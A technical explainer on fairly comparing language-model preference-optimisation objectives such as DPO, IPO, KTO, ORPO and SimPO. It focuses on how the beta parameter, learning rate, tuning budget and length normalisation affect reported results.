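# Fair comparison of preference-optimisation methods: tuning, the beta parameter and reporting

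## Preference objectives and what it means for one to beat another

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. A developer first trains the model on a large body of text, then usually fine-tunes it on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The developer then trains it on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses: the chosen response, which a human or an AI judge preferred, and the rejected response.

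The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training the language model on the pairs with a single loss function, or objective, could replace both steps. This method, DPO, spread quickly, and other researchers have since published many variants, often with a table of results in which the new objective beats DPO. Such a table compares training runs, whose results depend on their settings, data and scoring method as well as on the objective.

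### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one. The usual link between scores and preferences is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

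$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 1 means judges prefer $y_w$ about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these percentages.

RLHF then trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to earn high reward while staying close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

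$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the reference, and beta sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

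The best possible model under this objective has a closed form. Divide the objective by $\beta$ and rearrange, and it becomes $\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, because it sums over every possible response. So Rafailov and colleagues solve for the reward instead:

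$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is to put the trainable model in place of $\pi^*$ and maximise the likelihood of the recorded preferences. With $h(y)$ for the log-ratio between the two models and $m$ for the margin,

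$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad m = h(y_w) - h(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

The implicit reward is $\beta h(y)$. Beta is the weight on the KL penalty and also multiplies the margin. If judges prefer $y_w$ 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, so the optimal margin is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1 at $\beta = 1$.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum. Nothing in the loss actively restrains the model before it reaches the optimum. This caveat applies to every comparison of DPO with another method.

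### Four other objectives in the same notation

With two more symbols, we can write the main variants. Let $a(y)$ be the average log-probability per token, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by the number of tokens in $y$, and let $o(y) = \log\frac{e^{a(y)}}{1-e^{a(y)}}$ be the corresponding log-odds. Subscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses.

| Objective | Loss on one pair | Reference model | Averages over length | Parameters |
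|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | yes | no | $\beta$ |
| IPO | $\left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | yes | no | $\tau$ in place of $\beta$ |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(h_w - z_0))\big] + \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - h_l))\big]$ | yes | no | $\beta$, plus $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ |
| ORPO | $-a_w - \lambda\log\sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | no | yes | $\lambda$, no $\beta$ |
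| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$ | no | yes | $\beta$, plus $\gamma$ |

IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance to a finite target. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to fix a weakness in the Bradley-Terry step. If a dataset compares two responses only once, the observed preference is 100%, which Bradley-Terry can match only with an infinite reward gap. The optimum then gives the rejected response zero probability, however heavy the KL penalty. In their simplest example, which has two possible responses, one always preferred, and a uniform reference model, DPO drives the preferred response to probability 1 at every strength of the KL penalty. IPO stops at $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99% at $\tau = 0.1$.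 Their experiments are toy problems with three or four actions, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how much it matters for a language model.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) does not need paired responses. It needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable, so a dataset of $n$ pairs becomes $2n$ examples. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) base the objective on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses against a reference point. Their reference point, $z_0$, is a rough estimate of the current KL divergence, which they compute by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the relative importance of desirable and undesirable responses, and both default to 1.

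ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges preference training into SFT. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone and found that the probability of the rejected responses also rose. Their loss therefore keeps the SFT term, $-a_w$, and adds a penalty when the odds of the rejected response come too close to those of the chosen one. They set the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 0.25 for models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters.

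SimPO (simple preference optimisation) uses the average log-probability as the reward and requires the scaled gap to exceed a target margin, gamma. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that this reward matches how a model generates text, since generation uses no reference model. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

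An invented pair of responses shows how differently the five losses treat the same model. The chosen response has 50 tokens, and its log-probability has risen from −50 under the reference model to −45. The rejected response has 40 tokens, and its log-probability has fallen from −60 to −62. The margin is 5 − (−2) = 7. DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(0.7) = 0.40$, and further training on this pair would widen the margin. IPO at $\tau = 0.1$ has a target of 5, so its loss is $(7-5)^2 = 4$ and further training would narrow the margin. KTO at $\beta = 0.1$, with $z_0 = 1$ and both weights at 1, gives 0.40 for the chosen response and 0.43 for the rejected one. The per-token averages are −0.90 and −1.55, from which SimPO at $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ gives 0.55. ORPO at $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.93, nearly all of it from the SFT term. Because these losses have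 no common unit, training loss cannot be used to rank two objectives, and every comparison needs an outside measure.

### What the letter beta names

Beta has different meanings in different methods, so a value copied from one method to another can mean something different there. In DPO, beta multiplies a difference of log-probabilities summed over whole responses, while in SimPO it multiplies a difference of per-token averages, which are far smaller numbers. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduce beta in KTO as a measure of risk aversion. They find that its effect resembles that of DPO's beta, but warn that the best settings for DPO may not be the best for KTO.

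The best value of beta therefore differs between methods. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned beta for each method on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They found best values of 0.003 for DPO, 0.001 for IPO and 1.0 for SimPO. Using DPO's value for SimPO in that setup would make beta more than 300 times too small.

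The original ORPO has no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues add one that multiplies the log-odds difference inside the sigmoid, so $\beta = 1$ gives the original penalty. They also note that some codebases use "beta" for the loss weight, which is $\lambda$ in the table above. So "ORPO with beta 0.1" may describe a run with a flatter sigmoid, or a run that multiplies the whole preference term by 0.1 before adding it to the SFT term.

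With IPO the trouble is where the constants go. Azar and colleagues call the parameter $\tau$ and put an extra $\tau$ in front of the square. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) has the same loss without the factor in front, and so do Meng and colleagues. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) has $\lambda$ for the same parameter, although it has nothing to do with ORPO's $\lambda$, and Gorbatovski and colleagues write $\beta$. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), moves the parameter inside the square. Raheja and Pochhi do too, but with a target of 1 where the earlier survey has one half. Setting the parameter to 0.1 in each form gives:

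| Form of the IPO loss | Where it appears | Margin at the minimum | Steepness of the loss at $m = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau\left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | Azar and colleagues | 5 | 1 |
| $\left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | Meng and colleagues | 5 | 10 |
| $\left(\beta m - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$ | *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* | 5 | 0.1 |
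| $(\beta m - 1)^2$ | Raheja and Pochhi | 10 | 0.2 |

The first three forms have the same target. The last one doubles it, so a researcher using that formula has to set $\beta = 2\tau$ to get the loss of Azar and colleagues. The steepness of the loss varies a hundredfold across the forms. Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels most of such a constant factor, but plain gradient descent does not.

Papers sometimes also copy formulas incorrectly. In Meng and colleagues' table of objectives, the rejected term of KTO has the opposite sign from the original, so training on the printed formula would make rejected responses more likely.

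### Three senses of "better"

Hyperparameters are the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as beta, gamma or the number of examples per update. Ethayarajh and colleagues found their results more sensitive to the learning rate, which scales each update, than to any other hyperparameter. The random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models.

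Three benchmarks supply many of the scores:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own, and the usual score is the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won after a statistical adjustment for response length.
- Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from an older version of GPT-4.
- GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics word problems with answers that a program can check.

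For a given score, "A beats B" might mean that A is better when both methods are tuned as well as possible, when each has a stated tuning budget, such as three attempts, or when both use default settings. The invented win rates below cover three methods with six configurations each. The budget column shows the average win rate from trying three of the six at random and keeping the best.

| Method | Default | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Best of three random tries | Best of all six |
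|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **24** | 23 | 24 | 25 | 23 | 24 | 24.50 | 25 |
| B | 20 | 23 | 27 | 22 | 26 | 21 | **25.85** | 27 |
| C | 15 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 24.05 | **29** |

Each of the three methods wins once, so a paper could truthfully report any of them as the winner. A hardly responds to tuning, so it is the safe choice for someone who can do only one run. C has one excellent configuration and five poor ones, so half the time, three random tries miss the excellent one.

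A claim that one objective is better than another is about how they compare under the best possible tuning. Nobody can observe that comparison, because a search covers a finite list of configurations and an untried one might have reversed the ranking. In practice, the claim is about performance under a large tuning budget, and readers need to know how large. For example, Meng and colleagues state that they thoroughly tuned every baseline and report the best result for each. This is a claim about tuned performance, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

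Defaults have a different weakness, because they were chosen for a particular method. Unless they state otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues train every method at DPO's default learning rate. For KTO in practice, they recommend $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times the DPO default for models of about 8 billion parameters. Replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's GSM8K score from 40.0 to 53.5. Using DPO's learning rate is unlikely to explain a win by KTO, but the 13.5-point gap is specific to those settings and could be larger or smaller with each method at its own best settings.

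It also matters which method was left untuned. In the original DPO experiments on summarisation, DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries, and PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, won 57%. Rafailov and colleagues note that they did not meaningfully tune DPO's beta. This does not weaken the conclusion that DPO did better, since tuning could only have raised its score. In later papers DPO is usually the losing method, and if its beta was not tuned, that could account for the whole result.

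## What beta does during training

Beta is usually read as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller beta should let the trained model move further. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes low values as favouring aggressive updates and high values cautious ones. This reading is correct at the optimum, where the best margin is inversely proportional to beta.

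Most training runs, however, have no such optimum. A typical dataset records only one comparison per pair, so the DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. How far the model moves then depends on how quickly the margin grows and when it stops growing, both of which beta affects.

### The gradient in the margin

The DPO loss on one pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$. Its derivative in the margin is

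$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial m} = -\frac{\beta\, e^{-\beta m}}{1+e^{-\beta m}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The minus sign means that training raises the margin. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the probability that the model's implicit rewards assign to the wrong preference. It is one half at the start, when the trained model and the reference model are the same, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The beta in front multiplies the whole gradient, so the first updates are proportional to beta under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes these updates ten times smaller, as a tenfold cut in the learning rate would.

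A small beta gives a weak push that lasts a long time, whereas the stronger push from a large beta soon fades. For the invented pair from earlier, which has a margin of 7, the gradient has size 0.005 at $\beta = 0.01$, 0.033 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.0009 at $\beta = 1$. At any margin, the gradient is largest when $\beta m$ is about 1.28. Below that point, raising beta makes the update larger, contrary to the textbook reading.

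Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, notes that KTO and SimPO have the same factor of beta in their gradients. In IPO, the gradient at zero margin is $1/\tau$, so lowering $\tau$ instead makes the first updates larger.

Kruzhilov measured how beta affects gradient size in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using plain SGD at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The model was trained on about 36,000 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-annotated dataset. At the first logged step, the average gradient per weight was $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\beta = 0.0005$, $8.4 \times 10^{-6}$ at 0.001 and $16.4 \times 10^{-6}$ at 0.002. The gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2%, and this held up to $\beta = 0.01$.

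### Where training stops

To get from the gradient to the final margin, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops moving once its gradient falls below a tolerance, $\tau$ (unrelated to IPO's parameter). The tolerance stands for everything that brings a run to an end: noise from random batches, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ and solving for the margin gives

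$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

With $\tau = 0.0006$, four values of beta come out as follows:

| Beta | Gradient at the start, $\beta/2$ | Final margin, $m^*$ | Scaled margin, $\beta m^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00276 | 0.00138 | 464 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 275 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 51 | 5.11 |

At $\beta = 0.001$ the gradient is below the tolerance from the first step, so the model never leaves the reference. Kruzhilov calls this the dead zone, and it covers every beta up to $2\tau$, here 0.0012. Above it the final margin rises steeply to a peak. Setting the derivative of $m^*$ to zero, with $v = \beta/\tau - 1$, gives $\log v = 1 + 1/v$. This has the solution $v \approx 3.59$, so the peak is at $\beta \approx 4.6\tau$, the second row of the table. The margin then declines, but more slowly than the textbook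 reading implies. Between the second row and the last, beta rises 36-fold and the margin falls ninefold.

The HelpSteer3 experiments have the same overall shape. Kruzhilov trained for six passes over the data at each of 14 betas and estimated KL divergence from eight sampled responses to each of 256 validation prompts. A selection of the results:

| Beta | Seeds | KL per token | Mean margin on validation pairs |
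|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 4 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 15 |

If a smaller beta always allowed more movement, the first row would have the highest KL. Instead KL peaks between 0.0025 and 0.003. It is 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, a gap many times the spread between seeds. (For these two settings Kruzhilov gives the number of seeds as five in one place and four in another, with the same KL values.)

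The match in shape is limited evidence for the model, because the tolerance was not known in advance. Kruzhilov estimates it as 0.00060 from the location of the peak and 0.00064 from the shape of the whole curve. Both estimates use the same sweep, so their agreement is a consistency check, not a successful prediction. The heights differ, with the measured mean margin at the peak about a third of the predicted 464. The model describes a single pair, while a real run trains on thousands of pairs whose gradients interact.

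The dead zone is the weakest part of the model. The fitted tolerance puts $\beta = 0.001$ inside the zone, yet the KL there was 0.35, higher than the 0.29 at $\beta = 0.02$. Kruzhilov accepts that the zone is not absolute and suggests that random updates can still move the model. Slow training is a simpler explanation. While $\beta m$ is small, each SGD step adds roughly $\eta g^2 \beta / 2$ to the margin, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ measures how strongly the margin responds to the weights. Kruzhilov puts $g$ at about 250 early in training, and the learning rates add up to 0.908 over the run. These values give margins of 28 at $\beta = 0.001$ and 14 at $\beta = 0.0005$, and the measured margins were 28 and 16. The estimate is rough, and it is too low at larger betas because $g$ grows as the model moves. Still, it suggests that more steps would have taken the runs at the smallest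 betas further.

The evidence also comes only from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, which Kruzhilov trained with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. The sweep measures distance from the reference model, not quality, so it cannot show which beta produces the best model.

### Why loss curves cannot be compared across beta

The DPO loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 at $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 50 at $\beta = 0.02$ both give a loss of 0.31. A margin of 20 gives a loss of 0.127 at $\beta = 0.1$ but 0.683 at $\beta = 0.001$, barely below the 0.693 where every run starts. A run with a small beta can therefore learn a lot while its loss curve looks flat.

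Kruzhilov produced a striking case with Qwen3-4B and UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-rated responses. One setting had $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. The other doubled beta and halved the learning rate, so the product of the two was the same. Averages over four seeds after six passes through the data were:

| Beta | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL per token | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate |
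|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.521 | 0.81 | 48.6% |
| 0.02 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62.4% |

The two settings have about the same validation loss, but their win rates differ by 14 points. These win rates are not comparable with published AlpacaEval 2 scores because the judge was Qwen2.5-14B rather than GPT-4 Turbo. A similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3 differed about tenfold in KL at nearly the same loss, though with only one seed each. Runs with the same product can still have different loss curves. On Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences, which is noisier, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03.

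Choosing beta by comparing the runs' validation losses is unsound, because each loss is calculated with that run's beta. To compare runs, a researcher needs a measure that does not include beta, such as the margin, the KL divergence or an outside benchmark. Kruzhilov computes a validation loss with beta set to 1 for every run, using the trained model's log-probabilities without those of the reference model.

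Kruzhilov also proposes a change to the training loss, called the centred softplus:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{c}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{c}}}{\partial m} = -\sigma(-\beta m)$$

This is the DPO loss minus $\log 2$, divided by beta, so the same model minimises both, but the gradient here starts at one half for every beta. Under the same stopping rule, the final margin becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$, with no dead zone and no peak, so a smaller beta means more movement. As beta approaches zero, the loss approaches $-m/2$, a straight line with no lower limit. Kruzhilov found training less stable there.

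Kruzhilov does not claim that the new loss, the centred softplus, trains better models. With SGD, multiplying its learning rate by beta should make it equivalent to DPO, and an experiment on HelpSteer3 was consistent with that. Over eight paired seeds, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% and the centred softplus 55.5%, a difference well within the noise. But if a researcher trained both with SGD at $\beta = 0.01$ and the same learning rate, the centred softplus would take steps 100 times as large. The benchmark might then show a clear difference between the two losses, even though they differ only by a constant and a scale factor.

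### AdamW, and why beta and the learning rate need a joint search

AdamW, the common version of Adam, cancels most of a constant factor such as beta because it divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of that gradient. Write the gradient as $\beta h$, with a bar for a running average. Leaving aside weight decay, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\bar{h}}{\sqrt{\overline{h^2}} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

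where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, that prevents division by zero. Beta makes a difference to the scale of the update only when $\epsilon/\beta$ is large enough to matter. Kruzhilov estimates the value of beta at which this term halves the update. At the start of training it was about $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on HH. Both thresholds fell as the gradients grew. Actual AdamW runs on UltraFeedback fit this picture: at $\beta = 10^{-6}$ and below the model stayed close to the reference, and at $\beta = 0.001$ it learned clearly.

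Common values of beta, from 0.01 to 0.2, are at least about a thousand times these thresholds. Training with AdamW at these values therefore avoids the dead zone, and the textbook reading is a better guide than it is under SGD.

AdamW does not completely separate beta from the learning rate. Beta still sets the margin at which $\sigma(-\beta m)$ becomes small and a pair stops contributing, and the learning rate determines how soon the model reaches that margin. In a short run at a low learning rate, the margins may never get that large. Two small betas then produce nearly the same model, and a sweep appears to show that beta hardly matters. At a higher learning rate, the same two betas can produce quite different models.

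Under SGD the interaction is stronger, and the stopping model puts numbers on it. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the learning rate in the earlier example raises $\tau$ from 0.0006 to 0.0012:

| Beta | Final margin at the original learning rate | Final margin at half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00276 | 464 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 199 |

With any optimiser, the best beta at one learning rate may not be the best at another, so the search has to cover combinations of beta and learning rate. A DPO baseline may be far from its best if beta was swept at a single learning rate, particularly one chosen for the competing method.

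### Methods that adapt beta

Kruzhilov shows that DPO's beta can also be read as a ratio, $\beta = \lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $s$ is the scale of the noise in judges' choices. Standard DPO sets $s$ to 1. On this reading, beta should be smaller when labels are noisier, and since some comparisons are clearer than others, one value may not suit a whole dataset. Several methods therefore vary beta, or a related parameter, during training.

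Wu and colleagues began with an experiment on the HH dataset. With the original pairs, whose two responses are similar in quality, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. They then replaced the rejected responses with output from a small fine-tuned model, which made the pairs easier to tell apart. On those pairs a higher beta helped. Their method, β-DPO, sets beta afresh for each batch:

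$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the batch's average implicit reward gap, $M_0$ is a running average of that gap, $\beta_0$ is usually 0.1 and $\alpha$ controls how strongly beta adjusts. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a batch whose gap is 0.5 above the running average gets a beta of 0.13. The method also drops 20% of each batch and is more likely to keep pairs with a typical gap.

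Wu and colleagues intend the larger beta to make updates on easy pairs more cautious. By the gradient formula, a larger beta shrinks the update only for pairs with a scaled margin above about 1.28, and enlarges it for the rest. AdamW doesn't remove this effect, because its running averages cancel a constant factor but not one that changes from batch to batch. β-DPO therefore also changes how much weight each batch gets, and a gain over DPO could come from that.

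On HH with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO won 51.5% of comparisons against the dataset's chosen responses. The adaptive beta alone raised this to 55.2%, filtering alone to 53.4% and the two together to 57.1%. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the adaptive beta alone added less than one percentage point. The DPO baseline had beta fixed at 0.1. A sensitivity analysis also tests fixed values of 0.3 and 0.9 but nothing below 0.1, although the first experiment suggests that smaller values suit the original HH pairs. The results therefore do not show that adapting beta is better than choosing a good fixed value.

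Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a better test in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, because they tuned both DPO's learning rate and its beta, searching over beta values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They compared the tuned DPO with β-DPO, ε-DPO (Lee and colleagues, 2025) and their own method, RMiPO. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. "Base" models started from the researchers' own SFT and "Instruct" models from a released chat model.

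| Method | Settings searched, apart from learning rate | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| β-DPO | 24 | 15.7 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 43.4 |
| ε-DPO | 3 | 22.0 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 46.4 |
| SimPO | 24 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| RMiPO | 1 | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

β-DPO beat DPO clearly in two of the four columns, barely in a third, and lost by 3 points in the other, despite having eight times as many settings to choose from.

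ε-DPO did much better. As Liao and colleagues describe it, the method looks at how a pair's preference likelihood responds to a slight change in beta, and then gives that pair $\beta/(1+\epsilon)$, $\beta$ or $\beta(1+\epsilon)$. They started from $\beta = 0.01$ and tried values of $\epsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.02, so one adjustment changes beta by 2% at most. Adjustments that small are unlikely to explain a gain of 6 to 9 points unless they accumulate over training. The method adapts beta for each pair, which Wu and colleagues had found harmful with their own rule. On a dataset with 40% easy pairs, their per-pair version won 17% of comparisons, against 29% for ordinary DPO and 35% for the per-batch version.

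RMiPO leaves beta at 2.0 and adapts SimPO's target margin, gamma, instead. For each response it computes the pointwise mutual information, $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$, which measures how much more likely the prompt makes the response. With $\Delta$ for the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's, the rule is

$$\gamma = 0.3 + 1.3\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta)}$$

A pair with $\Delta = 0$ gets a target of 1.6, and a pair with $\Delta = 1$ gets 0.78, so the method sets a larger target gap when the prompt does less to separate the two responses. Liao and colleagues present RMiPO as free of manual tuning, but its constants come from the range that earlier work had searched for SimPO, and they affect the score somewhat. Across four choices of the lower and upper limits, the Llama 3 Instruct score ranged from 47.5% to 50.4%.

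Beta rescales the gradient and also shifts the point where training settles, since DPO's optimal margin depends on it. The case for adapting gamma rather than beta rests on the mistaken claim that beta only rescales the gradient, even though beta also appears inside the sigmoid in the formula used to make that case.

DPO also probably could have done better in this comparison. Liao and colleagues tested several beta values for DPO on Mistral 7B Base with another benchmark, MT-Bench. A beta of 0.01 did relatively well, while the other values did much worse, some of them worse than the SFT model. Since 0.01 is the lowest value in their search range, a lower one might have done better. Gorbatovski and colleagues found their best DPO result at 0.003 on a similar Llama model. The results for ε-DPO and RMiPO are good evidence that both beat DPO with beta between 0.01 and 0.1, but it is unknown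 how much of their lead would remain after a wider search.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats beta as a random quantity. Its loss is $-\log \mathbb{E}_\beta[\sigma(\beta m)]$, where the expectation is over a distribution of betas. Training fits the shape of that distribution along with the model. The paper tests log-normal and gamma distributions, both starting from an average beta of about 0.1. The win rates below are against the SFT model. PRISM is a preference dataset from a deliberately diverse group of annotators.

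| Method | PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | HH, Pythia 2.8B | HH, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 51.1% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
| MixDPO, log-normal | 59.6% | 67.6% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| MixDPO, gamma | 62.3% | 67.9% | 58.2% | 54.9% |

The gamma version has the best result on PRISM and by far the worst on HH. Imai and colleagues interpret the learned spread of beta as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset. The average beta is harder to interpret, because doubling every beta and halving every margin leaves the loss unchanged. The final average therefore depends partly on the learning rates for the model and the distribution.

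The comparison with DPO has the same gap as the one for β-DPO, since Imai and colleagues ran DPO only at $\beta = 0.1$. MixDPO can change its average beta as well as its spread, so it may have beaten DPO on PRISM because it moved to a better average. Running DPO at a fixed beta equal to the learned average, with the learning rate retuned, would test whether the spread itself helps.

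## Beta when rewards are averaged over response length

DPO sums rewards over the tokens in a response and SimPO averages them, so their betas are in different units. For responses of a few hundred tokens, beta has to be a few hundred times larger in SimPO to have the same effect. Versions of DPO that average over length need the same increase.

### Converting between totals and averages

Length-normalised DPO is the simplest case, because averaging is the only thing it changes. Write $L_w$ and $L_l$ for the number of tokens in the chosen and the rejected response, and $b$ for this method's beta:

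$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}} = -\log\sigma\left(b\left[\frac{h(y_w)}{L_w} - \frac{h(y_l)}{L_l}\right]\right)$$

If both responses have the same length $L$, the bracket is $m/L$ and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\frac{b}{L}m\big)$, which is ordinary DPO with $\beta = b/L$. The two losses are the same function of the model's weights, so their gradients match and the learning rate needs no adjustment.

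| Length-normalised beta | DPO beta at 100 tokens | DPO beta at 300 tokens | DPO beta at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.0020 |
| 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.0100 |

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) describes responses as often hundreds of tokens long, so 300 tokens is a reasonable example. At that length, the beta range of 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues searched for SimPO corresponds to a DPO beta of about 0.007 to 0.008, slightly below the lowest value they tried for DPO. The SimPO beta of 10 in their later experiments corresponds to a DPO beta of about 0.033. DPO's common default of 0.1 corresponds to a length-normalised beta of 30.

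Copying a beta of 0.1 into a length-normalised loss has the opposite effect, because it is equivalent to a DPO beta of 0.0003. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO's performance collapsed over three epochs with a beta of 0.1, and uses 2.5 instead.

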